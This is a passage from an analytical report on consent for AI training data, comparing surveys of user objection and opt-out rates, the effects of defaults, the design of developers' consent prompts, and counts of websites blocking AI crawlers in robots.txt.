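Consent requests also tire people. An author whose work appears in ten places, and who hears from twenty developers about each, has 200 requests to answer. The author can safely ignore them under an opt-in, where silence means no, but not under an opt-out, where developers can use the work unless the author refuses. Even with an opt-in, people may click yes to make the requests go away, or agree without noticing. Mireshghallah and Li report that OpenAI could train on a whole conversation if a user gave it a thumbs up or down, even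 if that user had opted out.

Collective decisions have a different drawback, because a majority vote would overrule one of the two poets in the liberty argument. Solove recognises that consent often isn't meaningful, but that protective rules can take away people's choices even more directly. Individual choice doesn't protect everyone from other people's decisions either. In Barocas and Nissenbaum's example, the few who agree expose the many who don't.

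One compromise, based on the medical model, is for a public body to limit what developers may do with anyone's data, while each person can still withhold their own. This would protect the poet who objects, but it wouldn't help one who favors a use the body has banned. It also leaves open who speaks for a group. Hutiri and colleagues point out that communities may regard folk songs and struggle songs as common property, in which case one singer's consent may be no more valid than a stranger's.

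### The facts in dispute

Evidence can't settle how much weight to give liberty or equality, but the disagreements above also turn on seven factual questions.

1. **How many people object, and how many would like to?** If most people who mind have already objected, there is less reason to reverse the default. A large gap between wishes and objections would support Newton-Rex and noyb.
2. **How much of the web has closed itself to AI crawlers?** Vincent's hope for bargaining power depends on people withholding a lot of data, or data that is especially valuable.
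3. **Who sets the opt-out?** If platforms and hosting companies set most signals, the signals say little about what individual authors want, and the liberty argument loses force.
4. **Do developers honour objections, and how much data do they get anyway?** Many stray copies would strengthen the case for opt-in. Widespread disregard for signals would make enforcement more urgent than the choice of default.
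5. **What does withdrawal do to models and their developers?** Barocas and Nissenbaum's reasoning suggests that a model can lose many contributors and still learn much the same things. People who expect leverage, and those who worry about small languages, both need the loss to be noticeable.
6. **Can public deliberation change how a model behaves?** If developers ignore the results, a collective decision gives people no more influence than an ignored objection.
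7. **Do people achieve more by acting together over data?** Complaints, court cases, licences and coordinated withdrawal might win concessions that scattered objections cannot, but organisers have to get enough people or valuable enough data behind them.

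## How many people object, and how many would like to

In surveys, far more people say they dislike AI training on their data than say they have opted out. The gap is hard to measure because developers don't publish the best figures and several of the surveys come from groups with a stake in the answer.

### What users tell surveyors

noyb paid the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 German users of Facebook or Instagram in June 2025, shortly after Meta began training on Europeans' public posts. In noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), 7% of respondents wanted Meta to train on their data, 66% were against it and 27% were indifferent. Men were more willing than women, at 10% compared with 4%.

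Most respondents knew about the plans, but 27% had never heard of them. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Recall was lowest among people aged 16 to 30, 21% of whom remembered hearing from Meta, compared with 48% of those over 60. People forget notices they have seen, so the survey doesn't establish noyb's conclusion that fewer than half of users saw a warning. noyb also estimates that 68.5 million people across the EU never heard of the change, but 27% of Meta's 274 million EU users would be 74 million, and awareness in Germany may differ from awareness elsewhere.

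noyb had an interest in the result. It had already sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action. A loaded question might have pushed some indifferent people into opposition, but it's unlikely to have hidden a majority in favour.

The American search company DuckDuckGo ran and paid for a survey of 1,944 US adults in June 2026. Its article, *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, reports that 53% of respondents didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Once they knew, 58% were uncomfortable with it, including 30% who were very uncomfortable. The company set quotas for age, gender and region, and gives a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, which doesn't account for the effect of the questions. The survey also asked whether people knew that courts can subpoena their chats and that a company's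 staff can read them, which may have made respondents warier. DuckDuckGo offers a private chatbot service, which it recommends at the end of the article.

PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, points out this conflict of interest and lists similar surveys by other companies. Usercentrics found that 59% of 10,000 consumers in Europe and the United States were uncomfortable with AI training on their data. Verve found that 65% of American and British consumers were worried about it, up from 45% two years earlier.

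An academic survey found less concern. For *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. They left privacy out of the invitation to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. About 74% of participants were not at all or only slightly concerned about companies training on their chats, which made training the least worrying of ten scenarios. Participants worried much more that a chatbot might trick someone into revealing bank details, or that a company might sell predictions about a user's finances to credit agencies. One of the five researchers worked at Google, which trains on chats, and the other four were at University College London.

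In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on the whole they considered it more sensitive than their emails or social media posts. How much they minded what companies did with the data depended partly on whether they had consented.

These results are compatible because the surveys asked different things. A person may not want Meta to train on their old holiday photos and still not worry about it much. Asking people what they want is the better way to test whether an opt-out default matches their wishes, but how much they worry probably better predicts whether they will look for a setting.

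### How many have opted out

Only 15 of Malki and colleagues' 211 participants (7.1%) said they had opted out of training. With so small a sample, the true share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%.

*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) gives a higher figure for people who use chatbots for emotional support. Of the participants shown a training opt-out, 14% had used one in earlier emotional conversations. By comparison, 46% of those shown a delete option had used one to remove sensitive chats.

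That study also asked how different privacy controls would affect people's willingness to use a chatbot. Participants were significantly less willing to use one with a training opt-out than one with deletion controls. Some found the opt-out hard to understand. It may also have put people off because they could infer from it that training was on. If so, developers have a commercial reason not to draw attention to the opt-out.

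Many users don't know that they can opt out of training. In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About 36% knew that a company could train on what they typed, but only 14% knew that they could opt out. Awareness was higher in the survey by Malki and colleagues, where 76% had heard of training on chats and 29% knew about the opt-out. In both surveys, the number who knew they could opt out was a little under two-fifths of the number who knew about the training.

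The survey by Malki and colleagues also helps to show whether people who don't opt out are content. Of the 211 participants, 55 were at least moderately concerned about training. At least 40 of those 55 had not opted out, even assuming that everyone who did opt out was in that group. The other 156 participants hardly minded. These users therefore look like a mixture of the populations described earlier, with most fairly content and a sizeable minority who minded but hadn't opted out.

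Better information might have closed much of that gap. Only 61 participants knew about the opt-out, and at most 15 of them, about a quarter, had used it. If everyone had known about it and opted out at the same rate, uptake would have been close to the 26% who were at least moderately concerned. That estimate is probably too high, because people who already knew about the setting are likely to care more about privacy than those who didn't.

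Some users also misunderstand what the setting does. When Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock-up, 54% correctly said that it would stop future training but leave in place what the model had already learned. Another 36% thought it would also remove what the model had learned, and 10% thought the company would continue training regardless. People in the last group have little reason to opt out, even if they strongly object to the training.

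OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could count their own opt-outs, but none of them appears to have published a figure, and regulators haven't provided one either. In May 2025, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) said it had required Meta to evaluate its safeguards in a report, expected that October. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the report is now due once Meta has completed a training run with European data. LinkedIn must submit a similar report within five months of starting to train on its European members' data, which it planned to do in early November 2025. The DPC's account of the two cases doesn't include the number of people who objected.

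Even a count of Meta's objection forms would miss users who kept their posts out of training by making them private instead. After the regulator raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the kinds of data it would train on and the period it would draw them from. This change applied to all its European members, including those who had done nothing to opt out.

### Why people stay with the default

Psychologists have studied defaults most closely in organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. One group read that they had moved to a state where people were donors only if they signed up, and another that they had moved to a state where everyone was a donor unless they refused. Both groups could confirm or change their status. A third group had to choose without a default. The share who agreed to donate was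 42% when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when there was no default.

Johnson and Goldstein suggested several reasons why defaults might matter. Changing a default takes effort, and people may put off an unpleasant decision. They may read the default as advice from whoever set it. They may also see it as something they already have, so changing it feels like giving something up. Effort can't explain much of the result in this experiment, because participants could change their answer with one click.

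Later research supports the general finding, but the effect varies widely. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, including Johnson, combined 58 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. The average effect was large enough to raise the share choosing an option from 50% to about 75%. Defaults had more influence when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and some studies found no effect. Published research may exaggerate the average, since journals are more likely to accept striking results. Maximilian Maier and colleagues argued in 2022 that evidence for nudges in general largely disappears after correcting for this, although many of those nudges, such as reminders, didn't involve defaults.

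A default can also change what people have formally agreed to without changing what happens. In 2019, Adam Arshad and colleagues compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in organ donation from deceased people between those with opt-in and opt-out systems. Hospitals often consult the family before taking organs, so the person's recorded status doesn't alone determine whether they donate. In AI training, if a user leaves the setting on, the developer can use the chats without asking anyone again, so the default should affect the outcome more directly than it does in organ donation.

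The explanations apply differently to AI training. Changing an account setting takes little effort once a person has found it, but someone who uses five chatbots has to find five settings. Inattention is probably more important, because many users don't know the setting exists. The default may also work as advice. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* gives the label of ChatGPT's training switch as "Improve the model for everyone". This presents sharing as a favour to other people, so turning the switch off may feel a little selfish. But people are less likely to follow implied advice from a company they distrust, and only 14% of respondents in DuckDuckGo's survey mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data.

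### Health records and tracking on phones

Two other opt-outs give a rough idea of what happens when millions of people face a similar choice. In England, the health service may use patients' confidential records for research and planning unless they opt out. In June 2021, more than a million people did so after doctors and campaigners publicised a plan to collect records from family doctors. The share of patients who had opted out rose from under 3% to about 5% over that summer, and the government postponed the plan.

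Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking a person across other companies' apps and websites. Estimates of how many people agree vary with who is counted. About a year after the change, the analytics company Flurry estimated that roughly a quarter of users worldwide agreed, while AppsFlyer, which counted only people who had seen the request, estimated nearly half. Before the change, iPhone users could already limit tracking through a setting, but industry estimates suggest that only about a fifth to a third had done so.

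| Choice | What happens if the person does nothing | Share who refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on chats, UK users surveyed by Malki and colleagues | The company may train on them | 7% |
| Music library AudioSparx's AI training deal | The deal includes their music | 10% |
| Use of health records in England, late 2021 | The health service may use them | About 5% |
| Tracking by iPhone apps, before April 2021 | Apps may track them | About 20–33% |
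| Tracking by iPhone apps, about a year after the change | Apps may not track them | About 50–75% |

The iPhone figures are the most useful comparison because they cover the same activity before and after the default changed. Refusal at least doubled by most of these estimates, though publicity about tracking may explain part of the rise. Both iPhone figures are well above the others, perhaps because people dislike tracking by advertisers more than they dislike medical research.

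AI training probably falls between medical research and tracking. It can produce something useful to everyone, as medical research does, and many users like the products. But it mostly benefits a company, and the user gets nothing obvious in return for agreeing, as with tracking. noyb's survey suggests that Meta's users feel about as strongly about AI training as iPhone users do about tracking, or more strongly. Apple wrote the main wording of the tracking request and put both answers in plain view, whereas an AI developer that asks its own users for data has a strong incentive to write a more persuasive request.

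England's experience suggests that publicity can quickly increase the number of people who opt out, but about 95% of patients remained in the scheme after the surge. If AI training followed the same pattern, a scandal might double the number of objectors and still leave developers with nearly all the data. A neutral request for permission could leave them with less than half.

In the organ donation experiment, participants who had to choose without a default answered almost exactly like those who had to opt out, which suggests that most people were willing to donate and that the opt-in default held them back. When people were asked explicitly about tracking, however, a large share were unwilling. An opt-out default can therefore match what people want in one case and override it in another, and the only way to tell is to ask them.

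### Anthropic's change of default

When Anthropic switched from opt-in to opt-out consent in 2025, it asked its users whether they would allow training on their data, but it did not ask neutrally. Wheeler (2025) recorded the switch in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), new users choose whether to allow training on their chats when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up window and had until 8 October to accept the terms and decide, ten days later than the deadline Mireshghallah and Li reported. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The new terms allow training only on new or resumed chats and coding sessions.

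Stanford University (2025) described this as "a quiet change". That seems unfair, since a window that users must answer is harder to miss than Meta's emails. But the window's design favored agreement. TechCrunch reported that it had a large "Accept" button above a much smaller training switch that was already on. Someone who clicked the button without reading would have agreed to training.

The window therefore combined a forced choice with an opt-out. Everyone who kept using Claude saw it, which partly addressed the problem of inattention. But the switch was on by default, which users may have taken as a recommendation. A user who left it on may have wanted to help, may not have cared, or may not have noticed it.

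Anthropic could help separate these explanations, because it should know what share of users had turned training on under the old policy and what share of those same users left it on under the new one. If the share rose from 5% to 80% (both figures are invented), three-quarters of users would have switched when the default changed. Some of them would have read the window and chosen deliberately, so the increase wouldn't measure only the effect of the default, but it would be much better evidence than a survey of 211 people.

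### How easy the controls are to find

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main policy, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find documents that users see only after signing up. OpenAI's rules were spread across at least six policies. They concluded that all six companies train on chats by default, and that some offer no way to opt out. They worked mainly from policies in force in May 2025, when Anthropic, according to Wheeler, still required users to opt in, so their description of Anthropic fits its later policy rather than the one in force at the time.

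If a company offers no opt-out, any user who looks for one will be counted as someone who didn't object, and better publicity can't change that.

In *Good Luck Opting Out*, Kraczon and Sherman (2026) describe a more hands-on test for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group. They followed the steps for opting out of the sale and sharing of personal data at 38 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, and the companies behind Gemini and Llama, and stopped just before submitting each request. Each researcher went through every site separately in a clean browser session, and the two then compared notes.

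The researchers identified eight kinds of manipulative design in companies' opt-out processes. At least 15 companies didn't clearly link to the opt-out from their homepage, and at least 15 made people submit several forms to opt out fully. More than 20 used confusing language. The dating app Bumble had a switch labelled "Do not sell or share my personal information" that was off by default, so users had to turn it on to stop the company from selling their data. The switch's colours could make people think they had already opted out. OpenAI's form offered to remove personal information from ChatGPT's answers, but didn't specifically offer to stop selling or sharing data.

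These findings apply only partly to AI training. Kraczon and Sherman didn't test training opt-outs, and they deliberately stayed logged out, while the training switch for chatbots is usually in the user's account settings. EPIC also campaigns for stronger privacy law. The report describes how the sites looked but doesn't measure how many people gave up because of it. Kraczon and Sherman instead cite an experiment by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, in which people who saw mildly manipulative designs were more than twice as likely to sign up for a dubious service as people who didn't.

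If mild manipulation has a similar effect on opt-outs, plainer design could noticeably raise uptake among people who already know they can refuse. It would do less for the large majority who don't know. A prompt that everyone has to answer would reach both groups, provided neither answer was preselected.

A single refusal could also cover every service. Some browsers can send each website a signal, called Global Privacy Control, to opt the user out of having their data sold or shared. Kraczon and Sherman count twelve US states that require companies to honour such signals. But PPC Land points out that the signal doesn't cover training on chats, so chatbot users still have to change the setting in each product.

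## How much of the web has closed itself to AI crawlers

Website owners who object to AI training can refuse AI crawlers in robots.txt, a public file, so researchers can count the refusals. The counts range from under 1% of sites to nearly two-thirds, depending mainly on which sites the researchers chose. Refusals multiplied in late 2023 and have probably grown slowly since.

### The 2024 audit

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) made the first large study of consent decay, the decline over time in the share of web data whose owners permit AI training. They examined three public collections of training text, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all derived from Common Crawl's archive. They took the 2,000 websites that supplied the most text to each collection, about 3,950 sites without duplicates. They also drew 10,000 sites at random from the ten million that appear in all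 three collections. They used the Internet Archive's old copies of web pages to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

Longpre and colleagues report their main results as shares of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. They treated all of a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one of seven organisations from every page. The seven were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Sites that barred crawlers from only some pages didn't count as restricted.

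The restricted share of the text in the three collections rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. Among the sites that supplied the most text, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. In C4 alone, it reached about 5% overall and just over 28% among the largest sources. Longpre and colleagues selected these sources only by how much text each supplied, though they describe them as the "most actively maintained, critical sources".

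Restrictive robots.txt files covered about 5% of the text. By number of sites, 26.5% of the largest sources and 3.4% of the random sample had such a file. 404 Media's *The backlash against AI scraping is real and measurable* mistakenly reported the 5% as the share of websites that had changed their robots.txt.

The 28% also covers only the 2,000 largest sources, which hold a fairly small part of C4's text. If the rest of the text is restricted at the random sample's rate of 3.4%, an overall restricted share of 5% implies that these sources hold about 7% of the text. Given the margin of error on the 5%, they could hold as much as 13%.

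Most of these owners barred OpenAI in particular. Among C4's largest sources, sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the text. The share was 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. A developer that few site owners had heard of could therefore obey every robots.txt file and still collect nearly all of this text.

The refusals also removed nothing from C4, which dates from April 2019. The audit estimates how much of C4's text a crawler that complies with the restrictions could no longer collect again, so the restrictions matter most for newer material.

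### Why terms of service give a higher figure

Longpre and colleagues found that 45% of C4's text came from sites whose terms of service restricted crawling or AI use, while about 5% came from sites with full robots.txt bans. The 45% figure is less certain because software classified the terms, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

Much of the gap comes from older terms of service. Many sites prohibited automated copying before chatbots existed, and terms that specifically mention generative AI became common only in 2024. Across the three collections, crawling restrictions in terms grew by 26% to 53% in the year to April 2024, which implies that between two-thirds and four-fifths of the text they covered in April 2024 was already covered a year earlier. Full bans in robots.txt grew by more than 500% in C4 and RefinedWeb over the same period.

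Owners could also set conditions in their terms that they couldn't express in robots.txt at the time, such as forbidding only commercial use. An owner who tried to do that through robots.txt might end up barring academic researchers too. Some owners got the crawlers' names wrong. On 4.5% of websites, robots.txt barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic says aren't its own, but not the company's actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

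The robots.txt figure therefore leaves out people who object only in their terms of service, while the terms figure includes site owners who copied a general ban years ago and may have no opinion about AI. Robots.txt is the better predictor of what a model will learn because most crawlers ignore terms of service, though the terms could still matter in court.

### Growth since 2023

The surge in sites refusing AI crawlers began when site owners learned the crawlers' names. OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot on 7 August 2023, and Google offered an opt-out on 28 September. Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* used monthly data on millions of sites from the HTTP Archive, a project that records how websites are built. The number of sites with a rule for GPTBot rose from zero to almost 125,000 in August and 578,000 by November. In 2025 it was still somewhere above 560,000, or roughly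 4% of the sites in the archive.

Robots.txt rules that name an AI crawler can allow it, but early on they almost never did. *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (2024) reports that in December 2023, 99.9% of the robots.txt files that mentioned Google-Extended, the name sites use to refuse Google's AI training, barred it from the whole site. Those files made up 1.6% of the 42 million examined.

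News publishers reacted much more strongly. For the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*, Richard Fletcher checked the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of 2023, 48% blocked OpenAI and 24% blocked Google's AI crawler. In the United States 79% blocked OpenAI, compared with 20% in Mexico and Poland, which is only three sites in each country. Among outlets that began in print, 57% blocked OpenAI, compared with 31% of those that began online. None of the sites that blocked either company lifted the block that year.

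*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) followed 40,455 sites that had stayed among the world's 100,000 most popular for two years. After an initial surge, the share that completely barred at least one AI crawler levelled off at 12–14% for the most popular sites and 8–10% for the rest. The share rose again, by a smaller amount, after August 2024, when the EU's AI Act had just come into force. Among the most popular sites, it then fell slightly in October, at the end of the period.

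Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the sites dropped their restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. Future, a large magazine publisher, unblocked GPTBot on more than ten sites in May 2024, but its chief executive said in August that the company had no partnership with OpenAI. Liu and colleagues suggest that some publishers may have made private deals.

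Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that some sites, particularly news outlets, blocked the popular AI crawlers except the one whose owner had a licence. A publisher that unblocks GPTBot after a deal may therefore still be wary of AI training.

Refusals seem to have kept rising slowly. Thunderbit, a software company, read the robots.txt files of 7,248 of the world's 10,000 most popular sites in 2026 and found that 17.0% had a rule specifically against AI crawlers. The closest earlier figure is Liu and colleagues' 12–14%, which also covers only named crawlers and sites with a readable file. Liu and colleagues' sites ranked in the top 5,000, where blocking is most common, so the real increase may be a little larger than the difference between the two figures. Month-to-month comparisons are less reliable. StackFox's *Who's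 Blocking AI?* (2026) reported that blocking of GPTBot rose from 15% in January to 17% in February, but its sample had changed from 10,000 sites to 7,636.

Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2–4% of all the text in the three collections, and 7–11% of the text from the largest sources, would come under full bans by April 2025. The later counts are of sites, so we can't use them to test the forecast directly, but the levelling-off in 2024 makes the figure for the largest sources look too high. Liu and colleagues estimated that the audit's software had misread about 10% of robots.txt files, but an error of that size couldn't have produced a more than fivefold rise in one year. Longpre's team has since corrected the fault.

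### Why the counts differ so much

The share of sites that block AI crawlers depends on which sites are counted, as three recent counts show. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a monitor run by the news industry standards body IPTC, covers about 500 publishers. In late November 2026, 49% of them blocked at least one of 63 AI crawlers, and 24% blocked more than 20.

Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services, visited 11,100 landing pages in October 2025 for its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026). For 12.7% of them, robots.txt disallowed at least one AI crawler by name.

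*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of young software and finance companies backed by the investor Y Combinator. On 7 October 2026, 18 of the 569 company sites with a usable result (3.2%) blocked an AI training crawler. Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but they fixed their counting rules before collecting the data.

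*The AI Bots That ~140 Million Websites Block the Most* (Stox, 2025) reports a count across a large part of the web, far more than the news monitor covers. Stox works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools.

| Count | Sites | Date | What counts as refusal | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stox | About 140 million | May 2025 | Rule naming GPTBot | 0.5% |
| Mehri and colleagues | 569 start-ups | October 2026 | Block on any training crawler | 3.2% |
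| Stox | About 140 million | May 2025 | Any rule that shuts out GPTBot | 5.9% |
| Zyte | 11,100 popular landing pages | October 2025 | Rule naming any AI crawler | 12.7% |
| Thunderbit | 7,248 of the top 10,000 | 2026 | Block on any AI crawler | 20.3% |
| IPTC | About 500 publishers | November 2026 | Block on any AI crawler | 49% |
| Zyte, newspapers only | 100 newspapers | October 2025 | Rule naming any AI crawler | 64% |

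A site's industry makes the largest difference. In Zyte's data, the share of sites closed to AI crawlers is 64% for newspapers, 49% for publishing, 24% for visual art, 3% for restaurants and zero for market research. Newspapers sell their text, whereas restaurants want as many people as possible to find their menus. Among news sites, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable outlets refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do.

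Researchers can therefore change the overall blocking rate by sampling a different mix of sites. Zyte took 100 sites from each of 111 industries, so fishery counts as much as newspapers in its 12.7% figure. HasData's *The AI Crawler Block Index* combined 9,746 popular sites with 1,148 news publishers in July 2026 and reported that 15% blocked an AI crawler. It also reported that publishers block five times as often as the open web. These figures imply rates of about 11% for the popular sites and 53% for the publishers, so including the publishers raised the overall rate by about four percentage points.

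In Lawenda's five-country crawl, only 0.70% to 3.82% of sites opted out, depending on the country, but sites in a popularity ranking opted out several times as often as the rest.

The share of the web closed to AI crawlers is usually higher when measured by text than by number of sites, because the sites with the most text are more likely to refuse. A newspaper with a million articles counts as one site but contributes many tokens. The share of text is more useful for estimating what a model will miss, while the share of sites is better for judging how many owners object.

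#### Blanket bans

Some owners bar every crawler from their site without mentioning AI. In Stox's data, including these general bans raises the share of sites that block GPTBot from 0.5% to 5.9%. An owner may have written such a ban years before AI crawlers existed, so it is weak evidence of their attitude to AI training, but it still keeps out crawlers that follow the site's rules. Researchers should include these bans when estimating how much text remains available, but not when estimating how many people object to AI.

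Fletcher's count for news sites included blanket blocks, which apply to all crawlers. In Mexico and Poland, they were the only reason any leading outlets were closed to Google's AI crawler. Liu and colleagues excluded blanket blocks from their count, but found them on less than 2% of popular sites. They also seem rare among the publishers that IPTC monitors, since only 1.2% block Bing's ordinary search crawler.

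*Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (Andrews, Zyte) adds the 27.2% of sites with a blanket ban to the 12.7% that name an AI crawler, for a total of 39.9%. The blanket-ban figure is hard to believe, because unless those sites made exceptions, more than a quarter of the world's most popular sites would be asking Google's search crawler to stay away. Zyte's companion article, *75% of the web uses robots.txt* (Andrews), puts the share of sites that bar all access to all pages at 1.4%. The 27.2% may include sites that bar crawlers only from certain pages, such as a checkout. This problem doesn't affect the count of sites that name an AI crawler.

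#### Missing files and other kinds of block

Counts also differ in how they treat sites without a robots.txt file. Zyte counts them as allowing all crawlers. Excluding them raises its figure from 12.7% to 16.8%, almost the same as Thunderbit's 17.0%.

Counts based on robots.txt miss owners who rely only on a network block. According to Luo's slides on *Somesite I Used to Crawl*, about 11% of the 10,000 most popular sites restrict AI crawlers in robots.txt and about 14% actively block them. Some sites do both, so the share that does at least one is between 14% and 25%.

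Newer files aimed at AI have added little to robots.txt so far. In *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues examined about four million domains and found that robots.txt remains the main way to give or refuse crawlers permission. Some owners, especially of technology sites, have begun to add ai.txt, a file specifically for AI permissions, which seldom contradicts their robots.txt. Others publish llms.txt, which directs language models to useful pages, including some that the site's own rules tell crawlers not to visit.

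### Refusing training but allowing search

When OpenAI introduced GPTBot in 2023, it had no separate crawler for AI search. It now has one, called OAI-SearchBot, which website owners block much less often than GPTBot.

| Sites | Block GPTBot (training) | Block OAI-SearchBot (search) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishers, IPTC | 38.1% | 20.0% |
| Popular landing pages, Zyte | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| About 140 million sites, Stox, named rules only | 0.50% | 0.08% |
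| The same sites, including blanket bans | 5.89% | 5.54% |

At least 18% of the publishers must therefore block GPTBot but not OAI-SearchBot. Among the start-ups, 15 of the 18 that blocked a training crawler did not block any AI search crawlers. Blanket bans can hide this pattern because they block both kinds of crawler, as Stox's last row shows.

Some owners have certainly chosen this combination. Zyte found that 1.7% of sites expressly allow OAI-SearchBot and 2.9% refuse it, while sites that refuse Common Crawl's crawler outnumber those that expressly allow it by 12 to 1. Andrews attributes the difference to the readers that AI search can send to a site. So far it sends few. Stox found that AI products accounted for 0.1% of referrals to about 35,000 websites, so owners who welcome AI search are mostly counting on it to send more readers later.

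Other owners may just have an old list. Someone who copied a list of crawler names in 2023 refused GPTBot but couldn't have refused a search crawler that didn't exist yet. Their site now looks as if they had chosen to refuse training and allow search. The figures for express permission are better evidence of a choice, and they are much smaller.

Some site owners have also become more open to training crawlers. Liu and colleagues counted 79 popular sites that expressly invited GPTBot, including shops and right-wing misinformation sites. Among the start-ups, 98 robots.txt files named GPTBot, but only 11 sites blocked it. In late 2023, by contrast, almost every file that mentioned Google-Extended refused it. The start-ups want attention and are hardly typical, but counting the files that mention AI crawlers no longer shows how many owners object.

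These counts suggest better prospects for bargaining than the averages do. Most site owners have not refused any AI crawlers, but those with the most text, especially newspapers, often have. They are also the most likely to have lawyers and something to sell. People who make a living from their own work without a company behind them are less likely to have these advantages.

### What artists know and can change

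Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, two-thirds of whom considered themselves professionals. More than 97% wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt.

Awareness among artists in general is probably even lower. The researchers recruited participants through their contacts and professional networks, and about 120 of the 203 already used Glaze, a program that alters images to make it harder for AI models to imitate an artist's style. Glaze users are likely to know more than most artists about other defences.

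The 119 artists who hadn't heard of robots.txt then read a short explanation. Nearly all understood it, and 75% of those who did said they would probably use it. But 77% of the newly informed group doubted that AI companies would comply. One asked why a company that copyright didn't stop would heed "a polite notice on a website".

Of the artists who already knew about robots.txt, 38 had a personal website, and 27 of those had never used the file to refuse AI crawlers, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over its contents. Five others could edit the file but also posted their work on platforms where they couldn't. Only 11 of the 203 artists, about 5%, had both known about robots.txt beforehand and used it on their own site.

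To see what artists' web hosts allow, the researchers collected 1,182 personal websites from the member lists of two American artists' associations and opened accounts with the most common hosts.

| Host | Share of artists' sites | Can the artist refuse AI crawlers in robots.txt? | Sites that do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squarespace | 20.7% | Yes, with a switch | 17% |
| ArtStation | 20.4% | No | 0% |
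| Wix, paid version | 9.3% | Yes, by editing the file | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio | 4.8% | No | 0% |
| Wix, free version | 3.5% | No | 0% |
| Weebly | 3.1% | No | 0% |
| Shopify | 1.7% | No | 0% |
| Carbonmade | 1.5% | No, the host does it for them | 100% |

Only about 30% of the artists used a host that let them refuse AI crawlers themselves. Squarespace has a switch for this, but 83% of the artists using Squarespace hadn't turned it on. Nearly all the artists in the survey said they wanted such a tool, but they were a different group, and some Squarespace users may never have come across the setting. Sites on these eight hosts that refused AI crawlers made up about 5% of the whole sample. Nearly a third of those were on Carbonmade, which bars GPTBot and Common Crawl's crawler for every customer and doesn't let artists change the robots.txt file.

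## Who sets the opt-out: website owners or platforms

The number of websites that refuse AI crawlers partly reflects the decisions of a few companies. Carbonmade refuses AI crawlers on behalf of the artists whose sites it hosts, and two shop platforms in central Europe now do the same for thousands of merchants. Cloudflare, whose network serves more than a fifth of web domains, has repeatedly changed the instructions for AI crawlers on its customers' sites.

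### Tracing refusals to their authors

In October 2026, Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain in Common Crawl's records to find out how many refusals come from site owners. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.3%) refused AI training. Lawenda didn't count bans on all crawlers, because they don't mention AI.

Lawenda then worked out who had written each refusal. Shop platforms and web hosts generate robots.txt files from templates, so a file that matches a company's template probably came from that company. Lawenda called a refusal from a template a default if the company includes it unless the owner changes the setting, and an option if the owner has to switch it on. Files that matched no known template but were byte-for-byte identical on at least two refusing sites probably came from a plugin or a copied list. Lawenda classed everything else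 as an individual file.

| Country | Sites that refuse AI training | Share of refusals set by a platform's default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Czech Republic | 3.82% | 78% |
| Slovakia | 2.94% | 71% |
| Poland | 2.08% | 15–20% |
| Hungary | 1.03% | 15–20% |
| Germany | 0.70% | 15–20% |

The Hungarian rate follows from the differences between countries in Lawenda's statistical models.

Individual files make up 42% of refusals in Poland, 51% in Hungary and 58% in Germany, but fewer owners than this wrote their own. Software seems to have generated 43% of the individual files. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences, such as blank lines and the site's own address, only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites had files that were still individual and so appear to have been written by their owners.

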